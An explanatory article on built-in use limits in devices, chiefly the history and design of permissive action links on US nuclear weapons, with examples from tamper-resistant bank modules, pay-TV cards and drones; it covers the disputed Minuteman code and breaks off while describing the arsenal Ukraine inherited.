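# Permissive action links, geofencing and built-in limits on weapons and dual-use devices

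## What is a built-in limit, and whom must it stop?

A built-in limit is a restriction on use that a maker engineers into a device or program. Some nuclear weapons contain a lock, called a permissive action link, that keeps them from arming until it receives the right code. Some drones check their position against a stored map and will not take off near an airport. Civilian satellite-navigation receivers stop working above a set speed. Tractors and machine tools carry restrictions in their firmware, the stored software that runs their hardware, and AI developers train their models to decline certain requests.

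Every built-in limit involves a supplier, who made or provided the device and set the limit, and a holder, who has physical possession of the device. The holder may be a person, an army or a state, and need not be the legal owner. Makers often sell one product at several levels of performance, and the difference lies in a setting that only the supplier controls. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist, recounts in his textbook *Security Engineering* (2020) that as Hurricane Irma approached in 2017, Tesla temporarily gave some customers' cars extra battery capacity to help the customers evacuate.

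Rules, licences and guards can also restrict how a device is used. A rule works only as far as the holder obeys it. A licence adds legal force. An export licence determines who may receive a device, and a software licence gives the supplier grounds to sue, but neither has any effect on the device once it is in an unfriendly workshop. A guard can use judgement, but he can also take a bribe or misunderstand what he sees. Banks send guards along with the engineers who service the computers that protect customers' PINs, and Anderson doubts that a minimum-wage guard can tell which of the engineer's tools belong to the repair. A built-in limit works without anyone's obedience or attention, and it goes wherever the device goes. The drawback is that whoever holds the device also holds the limit, and can work on defeating it for as long as he likes.

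### Accidents and opponents

Some limits are for safety, to prevent accidents, and others are for security, to resist a person trying to get past them. According to *Tamper Resistance* (Anderson and Kuhn, 1996), American designers gave nuclear artillery shells a sensor that must register an acceleration of 20,000 g, far more than a shell undergoes when it falls off a truck. The sensor is a safety feature because it would not stop a thief who fired the shell from a gun.

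A rough way to tell a safety feature from a security feature is to ask whether it would still work if instructions for defeating it were published. A childproof medicine bottle has its opening instructions on the lid and still works, because the child cannot read. A security feature depends on something the opponent lacks, such as a code, a tool or enough time. The same feature can serve both purposes. A drone's geofence, a boundary on a map that the drone checks against its own position, is a safety feature when a hobbyist drifts towards a runway and a security feature when a smuggler is flying. Success with hobbyists is therefore weak evidence that a geofence would stop smugglers.

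### Whom the limit must stop

Opponents differ in what they know, how long they have and how many copies of the device they can afford to ruin. From weakest to strongest:

- The careless user has no wish to defeat the limit and would usually stop at a warning.
- The thief wants the limit gone, but has one device, little knowledge of it and reason to hurry.
- The disobedient subordinate has training, lawful access and perhaps part of the code. He has to finish before his superiors notice.
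- The allied host is a state with the supplier's device on its territory. It has technicians and time to plan, and the main obstacle is the supplier's own people standing next to the device.
- The state with laboratories and months to spend has the device to itself, often in several copies.

A better-known ranking, published by IBM engineers in 1991, sorts opponents by skill and money, from "clever outsiders" through "knowledgeable insiders" to "funded organisations". Anderson and Kuhn put more weight on access, and say the critical question is always whether the opponent can get at the device unsupervised. A service engineer could disable the protection on one type of bank security module on one visit and take the keys on the next. Banks accepted this risk because they kept the modules under observation and controlled the visits. An allied host and a hostile state may employ equally good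 engineers, and the difference between them is whether the supplier still has someone present to supervise the device.

Spare copies matter nearly as much to an attacker. In the 1990s, a Cambridge team that reconstructed chip designs from the silicon usually needed about six copies of a chip to get the design right. According to Anderson and Kuhn, designers of nuclear weapons assume that a renegade government would sacrifice several stolen bombs, and some of its technicians, to get one that works.

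Attackers in the lower classes have become more capable since IBM defined its classes of attacker. In 1996 a focused ion beam workstation, which can cut and rebuild the wiring of a chip, cost several million dollars. Anderson reports that by 2020 anyone could rent one for about a hundred dollars an hour. He calls the IBM classes "a bit dated" for this reason, and adds that university teams and commercial competitors now belong among the funded organisations.

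The person a limit must stop may also be a customer with a good reason to bypass it. The maker of the OmniPod insulin pump restricted which controllers could command it. The Nightscout Foundation, a charity for diabetics, wanted the keys so that patients could adjust their own treatment, and Anderson's colleague Sergei Skorobogatov reverse-engineered the pump. A patient acting alone would rank near the bottom of the list above, but these patients had help from a Cambridge laboratory.

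### Picking, bypassing and tamper response

Someone can defeat a lock by picking it or bypassing it. Picking means getting the code by guessing it, stealing it or persuading someone to give it up. Bypassing means working around the lock without the code. A longer code or a cap on wrong guesses makes only picking harder.

Attackers often combine bypassing a limit with guessing the code. In March 2016 the director of the FBI, James Comey, demanded that Apple write software to open locked iPhones, and claimed that the bureau could not otherwise get into the phone of a gunman in San Bernardino, California. That model locked after ten wrong PINs. Anderson writes that Skorobogatov had a working attack by August. He bypassed the counter so that wrong guesses no longer counted, and could then try PINs one after another until he found the right one.

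Bypasses also tend to go through parts that nobody thought of as the lock. The Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration proposed in 1993, encrypted messages but attached to each one a field from which the FBI could recover the key. Its backers claimed that the casing could withstand a "very sophisticated, well funded adversary". The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a bypass that did not require breaking the casing. The check that tied the field to its message was only 16 bits long, which allows 65,536 values, so a user could try fields until one passed the check without letting the government recover the key.

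Tamper response disables a device when someone interferes with it. In early bank security modules, opening the lid cut the power to the memory, which erased the keys. A later module, IBM's 4758, had a membrane with four overlapping conducting patterns around its core, so a cut anywhere was likely to break a circuit. Anderson and his students attacked the 4758 from 2000 to 2005 and never found a way through the hardware. Their attacks succeeded through the software that most of its users ran. A programmer with access to the host computer could send a series of commands that made the module leak PINs or keys.

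A tamper response can also go off by mistake. Aircraft holds can fall to −40 °C, so a module that destroys itself when frozen cannot travel reliably by air, and Anderson's group bought modules on eBay that arrived dead. Suppliers who cannot tolerate dead devices make the trigger less sensitive or leave it out. Anderson and Kuhn describe a family of smartcard chips whose circuit for detecting one common attack gave so many false alarms that the cards' operating system stopped using it.

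### What "tamper-resistant" promises

Governments and banks buy tamper resistance by certificate. The usual yardstick is the American standard FIPS 140, and the original version of 1994, NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules*, set out "four increasing, qualitative levels of security". (NIST is the US standards agency.) For the physical casing, a table from Utimaco (2021), a vendor of such modules, gives these requirements:

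| Level | Physical security |
|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade equipment |
| 2 | Locks, or evidence of tampering |
| 3 | Detection of tampering, and a response to it, on covers and doors |
| 4 | A detecting and responding envelope, plus protection against abnormal operating conditions |

The current version, FIPS 140-3, took effect in September 2019, and NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* set September 2026 as the date when all certificates under the previous version move to a historical list. According to AMD's *Physical Security*, FIPS 140-3 still requires protection of the entire enclosure only at level 4, and a module should erase its unprotected secrets as soon as it detects tampering.

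Anderson thinks most buyers misread the scale. The gap between levels 3 and 4 is huge, and a Swiss army knife is sometimes enough to defeat a level 3 device. A certificate may also cover less than the buyer assumes. The 4758 had a level 4 certificate, the highest, but it covered only the hardware, and his group's attack exploited the software.

Anderson and Kuhn tested a European signals agency's claim that one family of chips contained the most secure processors on general sale. Kuhn broke a member of that family, the Dallas DS5002FP, in a student laboratory in under three months, using a personal computer and about $300 of extra equipment. His attack did not exploit any weakness in the chip's cipher or casing. In IBM's classification of attackers, he was a clever outsider, the weakest class.

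A senior agency official who read a draft of their paper agreed that nobody can keep the contents of a chip from a capable, motivated opponent and that "at most one can impose cost and delay". In 2001 Anderson knew of no technology that would protect a smartcard from a skilled and determined attacker. By the 2007 edition of his book, the attacker could face a year's delay and a cost of over a million dollars, with no certainty of success. In 2020 he expected the cost to fall to tens of thousands of dollars, and perhaps below ten thousand. The protection a supplier buys today can therefore weaken while the device is still in service.

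In 1996 Ross Anderson and Markus Kuhn knew of only two packages designed to withstand a funded organisation with unsupervised access, and both came from arms control. One of them, a set of seismic sensors for verifying a test ban, sat in a steel tube in a drill hole backfilled with concrete, and inspectors visited at random. The package had to detect tampering, which is easier than preventing it, and nobody needed to carry it around or use it every day.

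### One break, many devices

A class break is an attack that, once it succeeds on one device, works on every device of the same design. Satellite-TV cards often shared a single secret key, so a pirate who broke one card could sell hundreds of thousands of clones. Each bank card has its own key, so a thief who breaks one can steal from only one account.

Suppose a supplier sells 200,000 identical drones that all share one secret, and a team spends $1 million on engineering to remove the limit. That comes to $5 a drone across the fleet. If each drone instead had its own secret and disabled itself when someone tampered with it, the team would have to spend the $1 million again for each one. Removing the limit from the whole fleet would then cost $200 billion, and nobody would go beyond the first few drones.

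Real designs usually fall somewhere between, because some of what an attacker learns from the first device carries over to the next. The cost per freed device is roughly F/N + v, where F is the one-off engineering cost, N is the number of devices and v is the cost of the work each device needs separately. If F is still $1 million, N is 200,000 and v is $2,000 for a drone that sells for $1,000, each freed drone costs $2,005, which no hobbyist will pay. If half of all attempts also wreck the drone, each success takes two attempts and one ruined drone, raising the cost to $5,005. An army that wants thirty freed drones might still find the price reasonable, at $1 million for the engineering and about $150,000 for the rest.

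Giving each device a separate secret helps a supplier who fears mass use much more than one who fears a single use, as with a stolen nuclear weapon, because the opponent then has to defeat only one device.

### What counts as held, and five questions

A built-in limit held if someone who had the device and wanted to remove the limit could not get the restricted use out of it for as long as the supplier needed. A limit that nobody tried to defeat is untested and can't be counted as having held. Engineering can only make a limit harder and slower to defeat, so any judgment has to specify the opponent and, if the limit was defeated, how quickly and on how many devices. Secrecy also skews the record, because hobbyists publish their successes while a state that has opened another state's weapon has every reason to keep quiet.

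Five questions bring out most of what separates one built-in limit from another.

1. Where does the limit sit? In one generation of pay-TV card, a chip always worked out the key to the current programme and passed it to a second chip, which decided whether to release it. Pirates tapped the wire between the two. A check placed in front of a complete ability is easier to get around than an ability that is incomplete without the secret.
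2. Who holds the secret, and do devices share it? Separate secrets help only while the supplier's own list of them stays safe. The British signals agency GCHQ, according to documents that Edward Snowden leaked, got copies of the keys in millions of phone SIM cards by hacking the process by which their manufacturer, Gemalto, loaded them.
3. Does the device need the supplier to work? When pirate cards appeared, pay-TV operators broadcast a command that switched legitimate cards to new keys, and the pirates' customers lost their service until someone repeated the attack. Anderson judges that a device which goes online even occasionally needs much less physical protection. He also credits much of the fall in pay-TV losses to legal action against pirates.
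4. What does tampering do? It may do nothing, leave a mark for an inspector, erase a key or wreck the device, and the answer sets the price of a failed attempt.
5. Is an unrestricted substitute on sale? If it is, the lock may survive because nobody needs to break it, while the use it was meant to prevent goes ahead on other equipment. If there is none, even weak opponents find the time. "Star Trek", which viewers across Europe had picked up from British satellite broadcasts for years, went encrypted in 1993, and in Germany nobody could buy it legally at any price. A good many computer science students there and elsewhere began looking for flaws in the cards.

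## How does a permissive action link lock a nuclear weapon?

The United States built the first permissive action links, or PALs, in the early 1960s for weapons stationed with allied forces in Europe. Engineers designed them mainly to guard against the allied hosts, whose own aircraft often carried American bombs.

### American bombs on allied aircraft

The fissile core of an early nuclear bomb came in a separate capsule, and without the capsule the bomb held only conventional explosive. Custody of the bomb therefore depended on keeping hold of the capsule. In 1957, according to Elliott's *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control* (2005), the United States began to build its weapons intact and sealed. A sealed weapon was quicker to use and needed less maintenance, but anyone who had one also had its fissile core.

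Sealed weapons reached Europe in large numbers soon afterwards. Wider deployment to NATO bases began in early 1960, according to *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001), a history by an engineer at Sandia, the laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of American warheads. That December, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the congressional body that oversaw the weapons programme, went to see the results. Harold Agnew, who led the weapons division at Los Alamos, accompanied the committee as scientific adviser.

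On one runway the party found a fighter-bomber ready to take off with a live American nuclear weapon on board and a foreign pilot in the cockpit. It is unclear from accounts whether he was German or Turkish. The only sign of American control was a young sentry with a carbine. When someone asked the sentry what he would do if the pilot suddenly started to leave, he said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

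American law required the United States to keep possession of its weapons. The committee also asked whether the country had legally "lost possession" of those on allied aircraft, according to OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence* (2020), which reprints a guide to declassified records.

Earlier in 1960, two Sandia engineers, Leon Smith and Don Cotter, had briefed Agnew on a new switch that their colleague Don Wilkes had invented to prevent accidents. Missile warheads could carry sensors that kept the weapon from arming until they detected the forces of flight, but these would not work in a nuclear demolition charge, which never flies. Wilkes's switch sat inside the weapon and closed only on a particular series of electrical pulses from outside. Stevens calls this a code "but not in a cryptographic sense", because its purpose was to be unlike any signal that might arise by chance. Agnew saw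 that if the pulses were kept secret, the same switch could stop a pilot from arming a weapon without permission.

### Kennedy's order

A January 1961 memorandum set out the design. A small coded receiver would sit in a relatively inaccessible part of the weapon, with a cable running to a connector that a crew could reach. Until the right signal came through the connector, the receiver's switch would interrupt the circuits needed for arming. Bypassing the receiver would first require taking the weapon apart.

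On 6 April 1961 the Kennedy administration issued a memorandum on improving the security of nuclear weapons in NATO Europe against unauthorised use (number 36 in FAS's *NSAM List*, a catalogue of the president's national security directives). Three committees then studied the matter, and some members thought guards and procedures were enough. General Earl Partridge's group, which reported on the weapons in Europe in 1961, found the safeguards on weapons under American control adequate. It recommended steps to prevent the seizure of weapons assigned to other NATO forces, as OpEdNews relates, and noted that "permissive links" would strengthen control.

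The decision came on 6 June 1962 in National Security Action Memorandum 160. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) contains both Kennedy's order and the advice behind it, a memorandum by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. Wiesner named four things a PAL might be asked to do, each harder than the one before:

1. stop a single deranged person;
2. meet the legal and political requirements of American control;
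3. stop American or allied forces from using the weapons without authority in a crisis or in battle;
4. make a weapon useless to an organised group or a foreign power that had seized it.

He thought the available hardware would give "probably decisive protection" against a deranged individual and would deter unauthorised use by the forces holding the weapons. He did not review the legal question. He did not think the hardware could make a seized weapon useless, which he said would require a weapon that could destroy itself when someone tried to bypass the lock.

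Wiesner offered five packages. The smallest, at about $3 million, covered the warheads of the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied aircraft kept on alert, and could be complete by June 1963. The largest, at about $23 million, covered every weapon dispersed to NATO, including those of American units and of aircraft carriers in European waters, and would take until August 1964. Kennedy chose the largest, so the locks were no longer meant to restrain only allies. In March 1963 the government gave the programme its highest priority, according to the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963).

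Sandia had built the switch before anyone asked for it, so conversion kits for the first missiles reached the Air Force only about seven months after funding became available.

### Why the services resisted, and why they gave in

Officers objected that a lock took away some of a commander's independence if a distant headquarters held the code. They also objected that the lock could fail, and a weapon that does not work when ordered is useless as a deterrent. Weaver explains in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that engineers call this the "always/never" problem. A weapon must always work when its owner wants it to and never otherwise, but every switch added to prevent an unwanted detonation is one more part that can fail when the weapon is needed. The Army had made this objection in the late 1950s even to a safety sensor. Sandia had called the new device a "prescribed action link", but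 the military objected to the name and insisted on "permissive".

On reliability, Wiesner replied that the equipment was simple and that there was now agreement it would not make weapons less dependable. On the commander's independence, he said that headquarters could release the combination to the American custodian in the field during a crisis, making the weapon as ready as it had been before the lock. The president could therefore remove any delay caused by the lock in advance, though each release also removed the protection.

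Two Sandia engineers, Ken Flynn and Gene Ives, went to Europe to help units with the new equipment, whose batteries gave trouble, and Stevens credits them with easing some of what he calls extreme resentment. The services accepted PALs mainly because the locks gave them more freedom to move their weapons. Weapons concentrated in a few guarded depots are an easy target, and locking each one let commanders disperse them in a crisis without losing control of them. Elliott concludes that PALs, though meant to restrain the use of nuclear weapons, made it politically easier to deploy more of them. He gives no figures, but the incentive he describes is the one that persuaded the services.

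### Categories A to F

The first coded controls were mechanical combination locks, which blocked a socket, a circuit or access to the arming mechanism. They were a stopgap for weapons that engineers could not quickly refit, but about half the American nuclear weapons in Europe still relied on them in 1981. The lettered categories describe later devices.

| Type | Code length | Wrong tries | What it added |
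|---|---|---|---|
| Combination lock | 3 to 5 digits | Unlimited | Two people could each hold part of the number |
| Category A | 4 digits | Unlimited | An electromechanical switch for missiles; a crew plugged in a portable device to enter the code |
| Category B | 4 digits | Limited in later models | Control from an aircraft cockpit; crews could check a code, relock the weapon or change the code |
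| Category C | 6 digits | Limited | A longer code; possibly only a late version of B |
| Category D | 6 digits, several codes | Limited | Different codes to unlock different groups of weapons, to train crews and to disable the weapon |
| Category F | 12 digits | Limited | The functions of D with a much longer code |

A training code lets a crew practise the whole procedure. The weapon responds as if it had unlocked but stays locked. A disabling code lets an authorised crew put a weapon out of use before someone else takes it.

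The table is a reconstruction from open sources, which disagree in places. Some give category A five digits, and many leave out category C. In Elliott's list of the American stockpile around 2005, three versions of the B61 bomb carried by fighter-bombers have category F links, while the strategic bombs and the air- and sea-launched cruise missiles have category D. He could not find a category for the warheads of long-range missiles.

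### Guessing a code

Each added digit multiplies the number of possible codes by ten. If a code has n digits and its owner chose it at random, a person who can make k different guesses has a chance of k/10ⁿ of finding it. Open descriptions give no figure for how many tries a PAL allows, so take ten as an example:

- 4 digits allow 10,000 codes, and ten tries give a chance of 1 in 1,000.
- 6 digits allow a million codes, and the chance is 1 in 100,000.
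- 12 digits allow a trillion codes, and the chance is 1 in 100 billion.

Limiting the number of tries matters more than the length of a short code. Category A links allowed unlimited guesses, which Elliott notes assumed the weapon stayed in fairly safe hands. A thief would have time to try every combination, unlike a disobedient officer.

Code length matters more when an opponent captures many weapons. Suppose an army overruns a depot of 100 weapons, each with its own four-digit code. Ten tries on each would give it nearly a one in ten chance of unlocking at least one. With twelve-digit codes, the chance would be one in a billion.

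The designers gave up some of this margin so that one message could unlock a chosen group of weapons. A category D weapon could hold six different codes, any one of which would unlock it. With a million possible codes, ten tries have about a 1 in 17,000 chance of matching one of the six, compared with 1 in 100,000 for a single code. These odds also depend on the codes being random, which is why people still argue over whether the Air Force once kept its Minuteman missiles' codes at eight zeros.

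### From a stronger lock to a weapon that disables itself

A longer code or a cap on tries does not help against someone who bypasses the lock. The earliest PALs were attached to a weapon's electrical circuitry, and the designers soon recognised that this left them exposed. They first responded by putting the switch deep inside the weapon and disguising its appearance and markings, so that a person without the manual would not know what it was for. Both measures slow an intruder, but a state with laboratories has time to work around them, and Wiesner thought his hardware could not stop such a state.

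The Army and Air Force already had a way to keep weapons from an advancing enemy. Crews would fasten explosive charges to the outside of each weapon and blow it up just before the enemy arrived. A 1961 manual set out the procedure, with burning the weapons as the last resort. The method depended on soldiers choosing the right moment and surviving long enough to act. It also gave no protection if the guards themselves wanted the weapon.

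In 1961 scientists at Livermore, the other laboratory that designed American warheads, stopped trying to build an indestructible lock and worked instead on a weapon that would become unusable if anyone interfered with its PAL. Such a weapon needs only to detect an intruder and disable itself before he finishes. By 1964 they had shown that the approach worked. By then Kennedy's order had made it official policy to look for more advanced devices, and Wiesner had asked specifically for research into self-destruction.

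Sandia took over the work in mid-1963. Its engineers had no specification to design against, because nobody had defined the threats or the right response to them, so they assigned some of their own people to attack the designs, a practice they called "blackhatting". Tests of the original switch showed why this was needed. The National Security Agency, the American code-breaking service, spent about two weeks trying to pick the code on a prototype from Sandia and failed. John Kane, an engineer in the same Sandia division as the switch's inventor, was not satisfied with that result and found a way to pick it.

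Stevens suggests that deep knowledge of the technology may have mattered more here than independence from its designers. He had not worked on PALs himself and relied on documents and conversations for this part of the history. The episode is still a reason to be cautious about certificates, because a capable agency's failure to open the lock showed only that two weeks of its methods were not enough. From 1963 to 1965, Sandia also paid two outside firms to test rival designs.

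The advanced projects were complete by 1965, but Sandia shelved them until the military wanted them. The technology eventually went into category D and F PALs. In these, too many wrong codes or an attempt to bypass the PAL leaves the weapon inoperative until it is rebuilt at the factory. Donald Cotter, who had helped develop the PAL and later oversaw nuclear matters at the Pentagon, wrote in 1987 of both violent and nonviolent ways of disabling a warhead. Some later designs enclose the PAL, or the whole weapon, in a protective skin, and piercing it causes irreparable damage.

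Bank security modules use the same tamper response, but a false alarm is far more serious in a warhead. A bank can replace a disabled module from stock, whereas a warhead that disables itself by mistake in a crisis would be unavailable for the war, because the factory that could restore it is in Texas. The designers could accept that risk because the weapon is kept in guarded storage under controlled conditions and handled by trained crews, and because without this response someone else could obtain an intact weapon.

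### Locks that guard against accidents

A modern American warhead contains several other devices that keep its arming circuits open. Descriptions often confuse these devices with the PAL, but they differ in what closes them.

| Device | What it responds to | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| PAL | A secret code | A person without authority |
| Strong link | A distinctive signal, which need not be secret | Stray electricity in an accident |
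| Weak link | Heat or crushing, which make it fail for good | Detonation after the other barriers have failed |
| Environmental sensing device | The motion or pressure of flight | Accidents in handling and storage |

Environmental sensing devices came first. These sensors, typically accelerometers or barometers, stop a warhead from arming until it has undergone something like its proper flight. Sandia's staff nicknamed them "goofproofers", which annoyed the Air Force, and one manager was told that the Air Force had no "goof-offs". The sensors' obvious weakness is that a bomb falling out of a damaged aircraft can also meet the conditions for arming. In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two bombs, one of which came down under its parachute. Weaver reports that the break-up and fall had damaged or activated three of that bomb's four safety mechanisms,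 and a single switch kept it from detonating.

Sandia's engineers used strong links and weak links to prevent accidental detonation. They put the parts needed for detonation behind barriers that keep out electrical energy. Energy can get through only by way of strong links, mechanical switches that open the path when they receive a long, specific pattern, typically of 24 steps. A wrong pattern makes the link lock. The pattern has to be one that a fire, crash or short circuit is unlikely to produce, and the weapon does not hold the part that signals human intent until a crew sends it. Weak links are meant to prevent detonation if fire or impact destroys the barriers. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) defines a weak link as a part that the weapon needs to detonate and that fails predictably and irreversibly in a given kind of accident. The usual example is a component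 that melts well before the barriers do.

The American standard limits the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation to one in a million per accident, and one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions. Nobody could test a single switch to those levels. Weaver explains that designers instead combine independent systems. If two systems each have a one in a thousand chance of failure, the chance that both fail is one in a million. This holds only if no single event can defeat both, which he warns becomes harder to guarantee as designs grow more complex.

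The signal that opens a strong link passes the test for a safety feature, since publishing it would not make a fire more likely to reproduce it. The United States has mostly treated such signals as unclassified, while PAL codes are among the military's most closely guarded secrets. Elliott points out that a strong link also hinders unauthorised users, though he too regards it as mainly a safety device.

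Sandia kept PALs and the strong links used for safety physically separate and gave them to different parts of its organisation. Both are switches that stay open until needed, but safety engineers want the strong link to close as late as possible, ideally after the decision to strike is irrevocable. A PAL should close as soon as practicable after a valid order arrives, so that the weapon is ready. These aims conflicted in the B61-5 bomb, the first with the new safety hardware. The ageing F-4 aircraft that carried it for NATO could not send the strong link's signal in flight. The Air Force chose to do without that safety feature on the ground, so bombs stood on alert with one of their two protections against accidental detonation disabled. Stevens argued that the loading crew should instead send the signal when it entered the PAL code, which he believed was as late as practicable.

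### Who holds the codes

The codes that accompany the president of the United States prove to the officers who receive an order that it came from the president. They do not unlock weapons. Officers distinguish between an authorising message, which permits the use of a weapon, and an enabling message, which carries the code that makes use possible. President Carter's authentication codes reportedly went to the dry cleaner in one of his suits, but nobody could have used them to arm a weapon.

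Aircraft and missiles may have coded locks of their own. The crew of a B-1 bomber cannot reach the PALs from the cockpit, so ground staff unlock the bombs before take-off. A separate coded switch then prevents the crew from releasing the bombs until they receive another code. Submarines long relied instead on procedures that required much of the crew to cooperate to launch a missile, because messages reach submarines slowly and few outsiders could board one.

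Every choice of where to keep PAL codes has drawbacks. If one headquarters holds them all, an enemy who destroys it or cuts its communications leaves the whole arsenal locked. Giving every unit its own codes avoids this, but then the lock protects against little more than theft. Elliott treats this as a choice that no technology removes. The United States compromised by spreading the codes fairly widely, though not to the commanders of individual weapons, and planning to transmit them with an order when needed. Some air bases held encrypted codes, which were among the first things to be destroyed in an emergency.

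Recoding limits the damage from a leaked code, provided that staff can recode thousands of weapons quickly. The United States began developing the Code Management System in 1995 and brought it fully into operation in November 2001. The system uses software and hardware to do this, and can recode, lock and manage weapons while keeping the codes encrypted. By then, a PAL's secrecy depended as much on how codes were handled outside the weapon as on the switch inside it.

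### What is public and what is secret

The purpose of PALs, the 1961 design and Kennedy's order are well documented. Code lengths, the limit on tries and the existence of self-disablement are reasonably well documented, since several writers with access to officials agree on them. The actual codes, the number of tries, what the protective skin detects and how a weapon disables itself remain classified, so published accounts of the disabling mechanism are guesses.

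The most important open question is how the code works in the newest designs. In the 1961 design, the right code closes a switch in an otherwise complete weapon, so security relies heavily on hiding the switch and disabling the weapon if someone tampers with it. Cryptographers have suggested a stronger design, in which the weapon stores some of the information it needs for firing only in encrypted form and the code supplies the key. Cotter wrote that engineers had built cryptographic techniques into the coded switch, which is consistent with this idea but does not confirm it. The multiple codes of category D suggest that the simplest version of the idea is not enough, because six different codes cannot all be the same key. Each code would have to unlock another key inside the weapon.

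Peter Stein and Peter Feaver, who studied American control of nuclear weapons, reported in 1987 that specialists believed no one could detonate a weapon fitted with a later PAL without the code, even with a set of the weapon's drawings and the skills of a national laboratory. Outsiders cannot check this because the results of the laboratories' own attacks on these designs are secret. Despite this secrecy, the United States has offered some of its knowledge of PALs to other nuclear powers. It evidently worried more about what a non-nuclear state or a terrorist group might learn from the details than about rivals that already had nuclear weapons.

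## Have nuclear locks held against commanders, allies and Ukraine?

The laboratories' own attempts to defeat PALs are secret, so outsiders have to judge the locks by what happened to weapons in service. Most of the evidence on American commanders and allied hosts comes from the 1960s and 1970s. No state is publicly known to have seized a locked nuclear weapon from another. The closest case is Ukraine, which became independent in 1991 with the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its territory.

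### The Minuteman codes

A coded lock restrains a commander only if someone else controls the code. Thomas Power led Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, from 1957 to 1964. He could have launched them under certain conditions because his forces did not yet have coded locks. A general who had reported to Power later said he "used to worry that General Power was not stable".

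The Minuteman, a silo-based intercontinental missile, entered service during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The force grew to 1,000 missiles under Robert McNamara, defence secretary to Kennedy and Johnson. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who later founded Global Zero, a campaign to abolish nuclear weapons, claimed that the code for unlocking the missiles was eight zeros. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004), he described asking McNamara what he had believed about the locks in the 1960s. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014), which reports the Pentagon's denial, gives the period in question as 1962 to 1977.

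Blair called the device a PAL, but it controlled the missile, not the warhead. A crew needed the code to "enable" a Minuteman before it would accept a launch command. Eight random digits would have prevented guessing, but if the whole missile force knew the code, the lock added no protection beyond the other launch procedures.

Press reports revived Blair's claim in 2013, and the House Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon whether it was true. The Pentagon replied that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable a MM [Minuteman] ICBM". According to Commonplace Facts (2020), a blog, it added that a launch takes two separate processes. A crew first enables the missile, and two launch control centres must then command it to launch, using codes kept elsewhere. Blair stood by his story and called the reply misleading at best.

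The denial contradicts Blair on little except whether anyone ever enabled a missile with eight zeros. The Pentagon described the procedure in the present tense, while Blair was talking about the years before 1977. The codes that it placed outside the control centres belong to the launch command, while Blair's claim concerned the earlier step of enabling the missile. The denial is also compatible with the best document on the subject, an unclassified Air Force manual for Minuteman crews that took effect in June 1973. The panel for the enabling code had eight thumbwheel switches, which crews were to leave at 00000000 "under normal conditions", according to the manual.

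The zeros in that instruction may have been the working code, in which case the lock was always open, or a resting position that the crew would replace with the real code when an order supplied it. The manual is good evidence of what crews saw on the panel, but it does not settle which code the missiles would have accepted. On that point, the public evidence consists of conflicting accounts from Blair and the Pentagon. Blair also dated the arrival of effective controls on strategic missiles and bombers to 1976 or 1977, which fits his account but is not independent evidence for it.

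Even in Blair's account, nobody defeated the lock. The organisation the lock was supposed to restrain also controlled its setting, and it preferred a missile that would launch without delay. No crew launched a missile without authority in those years, but if Blair was right, that was because of the crews and the rule that two control centres must act together, rather than the lock.

American submarine crews relied on procedures instead of such locks and held their own enabling codes, according to *The Soviet Nuclear Weapon Legacy* (De Andreis and Calogero, 1995), a report for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. The Navy was planning to add use controls to its missile submarines in 1997.

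A government without locks on its nuclear weapons has cruder ways to keep them from its own military. By one account, the French government ordered the detonation of a nuclear device in Algeria during the generals' revolt against de Gaulle so that the military could not get hold of it.

### American weapons on allied bases

Some of the locks that Kennedy had ordered in June 1962 were in place by the Cuban missile crisis that October, but the Jupiter missiles in Turkey had none. Turkey controlled the missiles and the United States had custody of the warheads. On Kennedy's instructions, the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered the American commander in Turkey to destroy the missiles if anyone tried to launch them without the president's explicit permission. Harold Agnew had suggested the same remedy to the sentry on the runway, and it depended on an officer acting in time.

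In 1974 an armed quarrel broke out between two members of NATO. Thomas Reed, a former secretary of the Air Force, does not name them in his memoirs, but they were almost certainly Greece and Turkey, which came into conflict over Cyprus that summer. According to Reed, James Schlesinger, the defence secretary, learned that many of the tactical weapons, the shorter-range ones meant for the battlefield, still had no PAL, and that some military commanders in the two countries wanted the weapons.

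It is unclear how far those commanders went, and there is no sign that anyone tried to take a weapon. American guards stood between them and the bombs, as in 1960. The episode is therefore evidence about custody and shows little about PALs, except that the United States had not fitted them to the weapons for which Kennedy had ordered them.

Sources disagree about when the refit was complete. Reed dates it to 1976, two years after the quarrel, but combination locks still guarded about half the weapons in Europe in 1981, and some were in use as late as 1987. The dates are easier to reconcile if a combination lock counts as a PAL. Every weapon may then have had some coded control by 1976, while many still lacked Sandia's electromechanical switch, though even on the most generous reading the two-year programme took fourteen years.

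During that time official US policy was to lock the country's weapons in Europe, but a defence secretary found out only in a crisis how many had no lock. Blair similarly complained that the civilians in charge did not know the real state of the locks on the Minuteman. A built-in limit can fail because the holder defeats it, but also because the supplier's own forces have not installed it or have left it open.

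### What Ukraine inherited

Moscow had put its weapons in Ukraine when both were part of the Soviet Union, and it had never planned for Ukraine to become a foreign state with the weapons still there. *Interpreting the Bomb* (Sinovets and Budjeryn, 2017), which draws on Ukrainian and American archives and interviews, lists 176 intercontinental missiles in silos, carrying 1,240 warheads. Ukraine also had 44 long-range bombers with their cruise missiles, and 2,883 tactical weapons.

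Other counts differ. Budjeryn (2022), in *Non-Proliferation and State Succession*, gives about 2,600 tactical weapons and reports cruise missile totals ranging from 588 to more than 1,000. The ballistic missile figures are firmer, because the strategic arms treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1991 required each side to declare its missiles and bombers.

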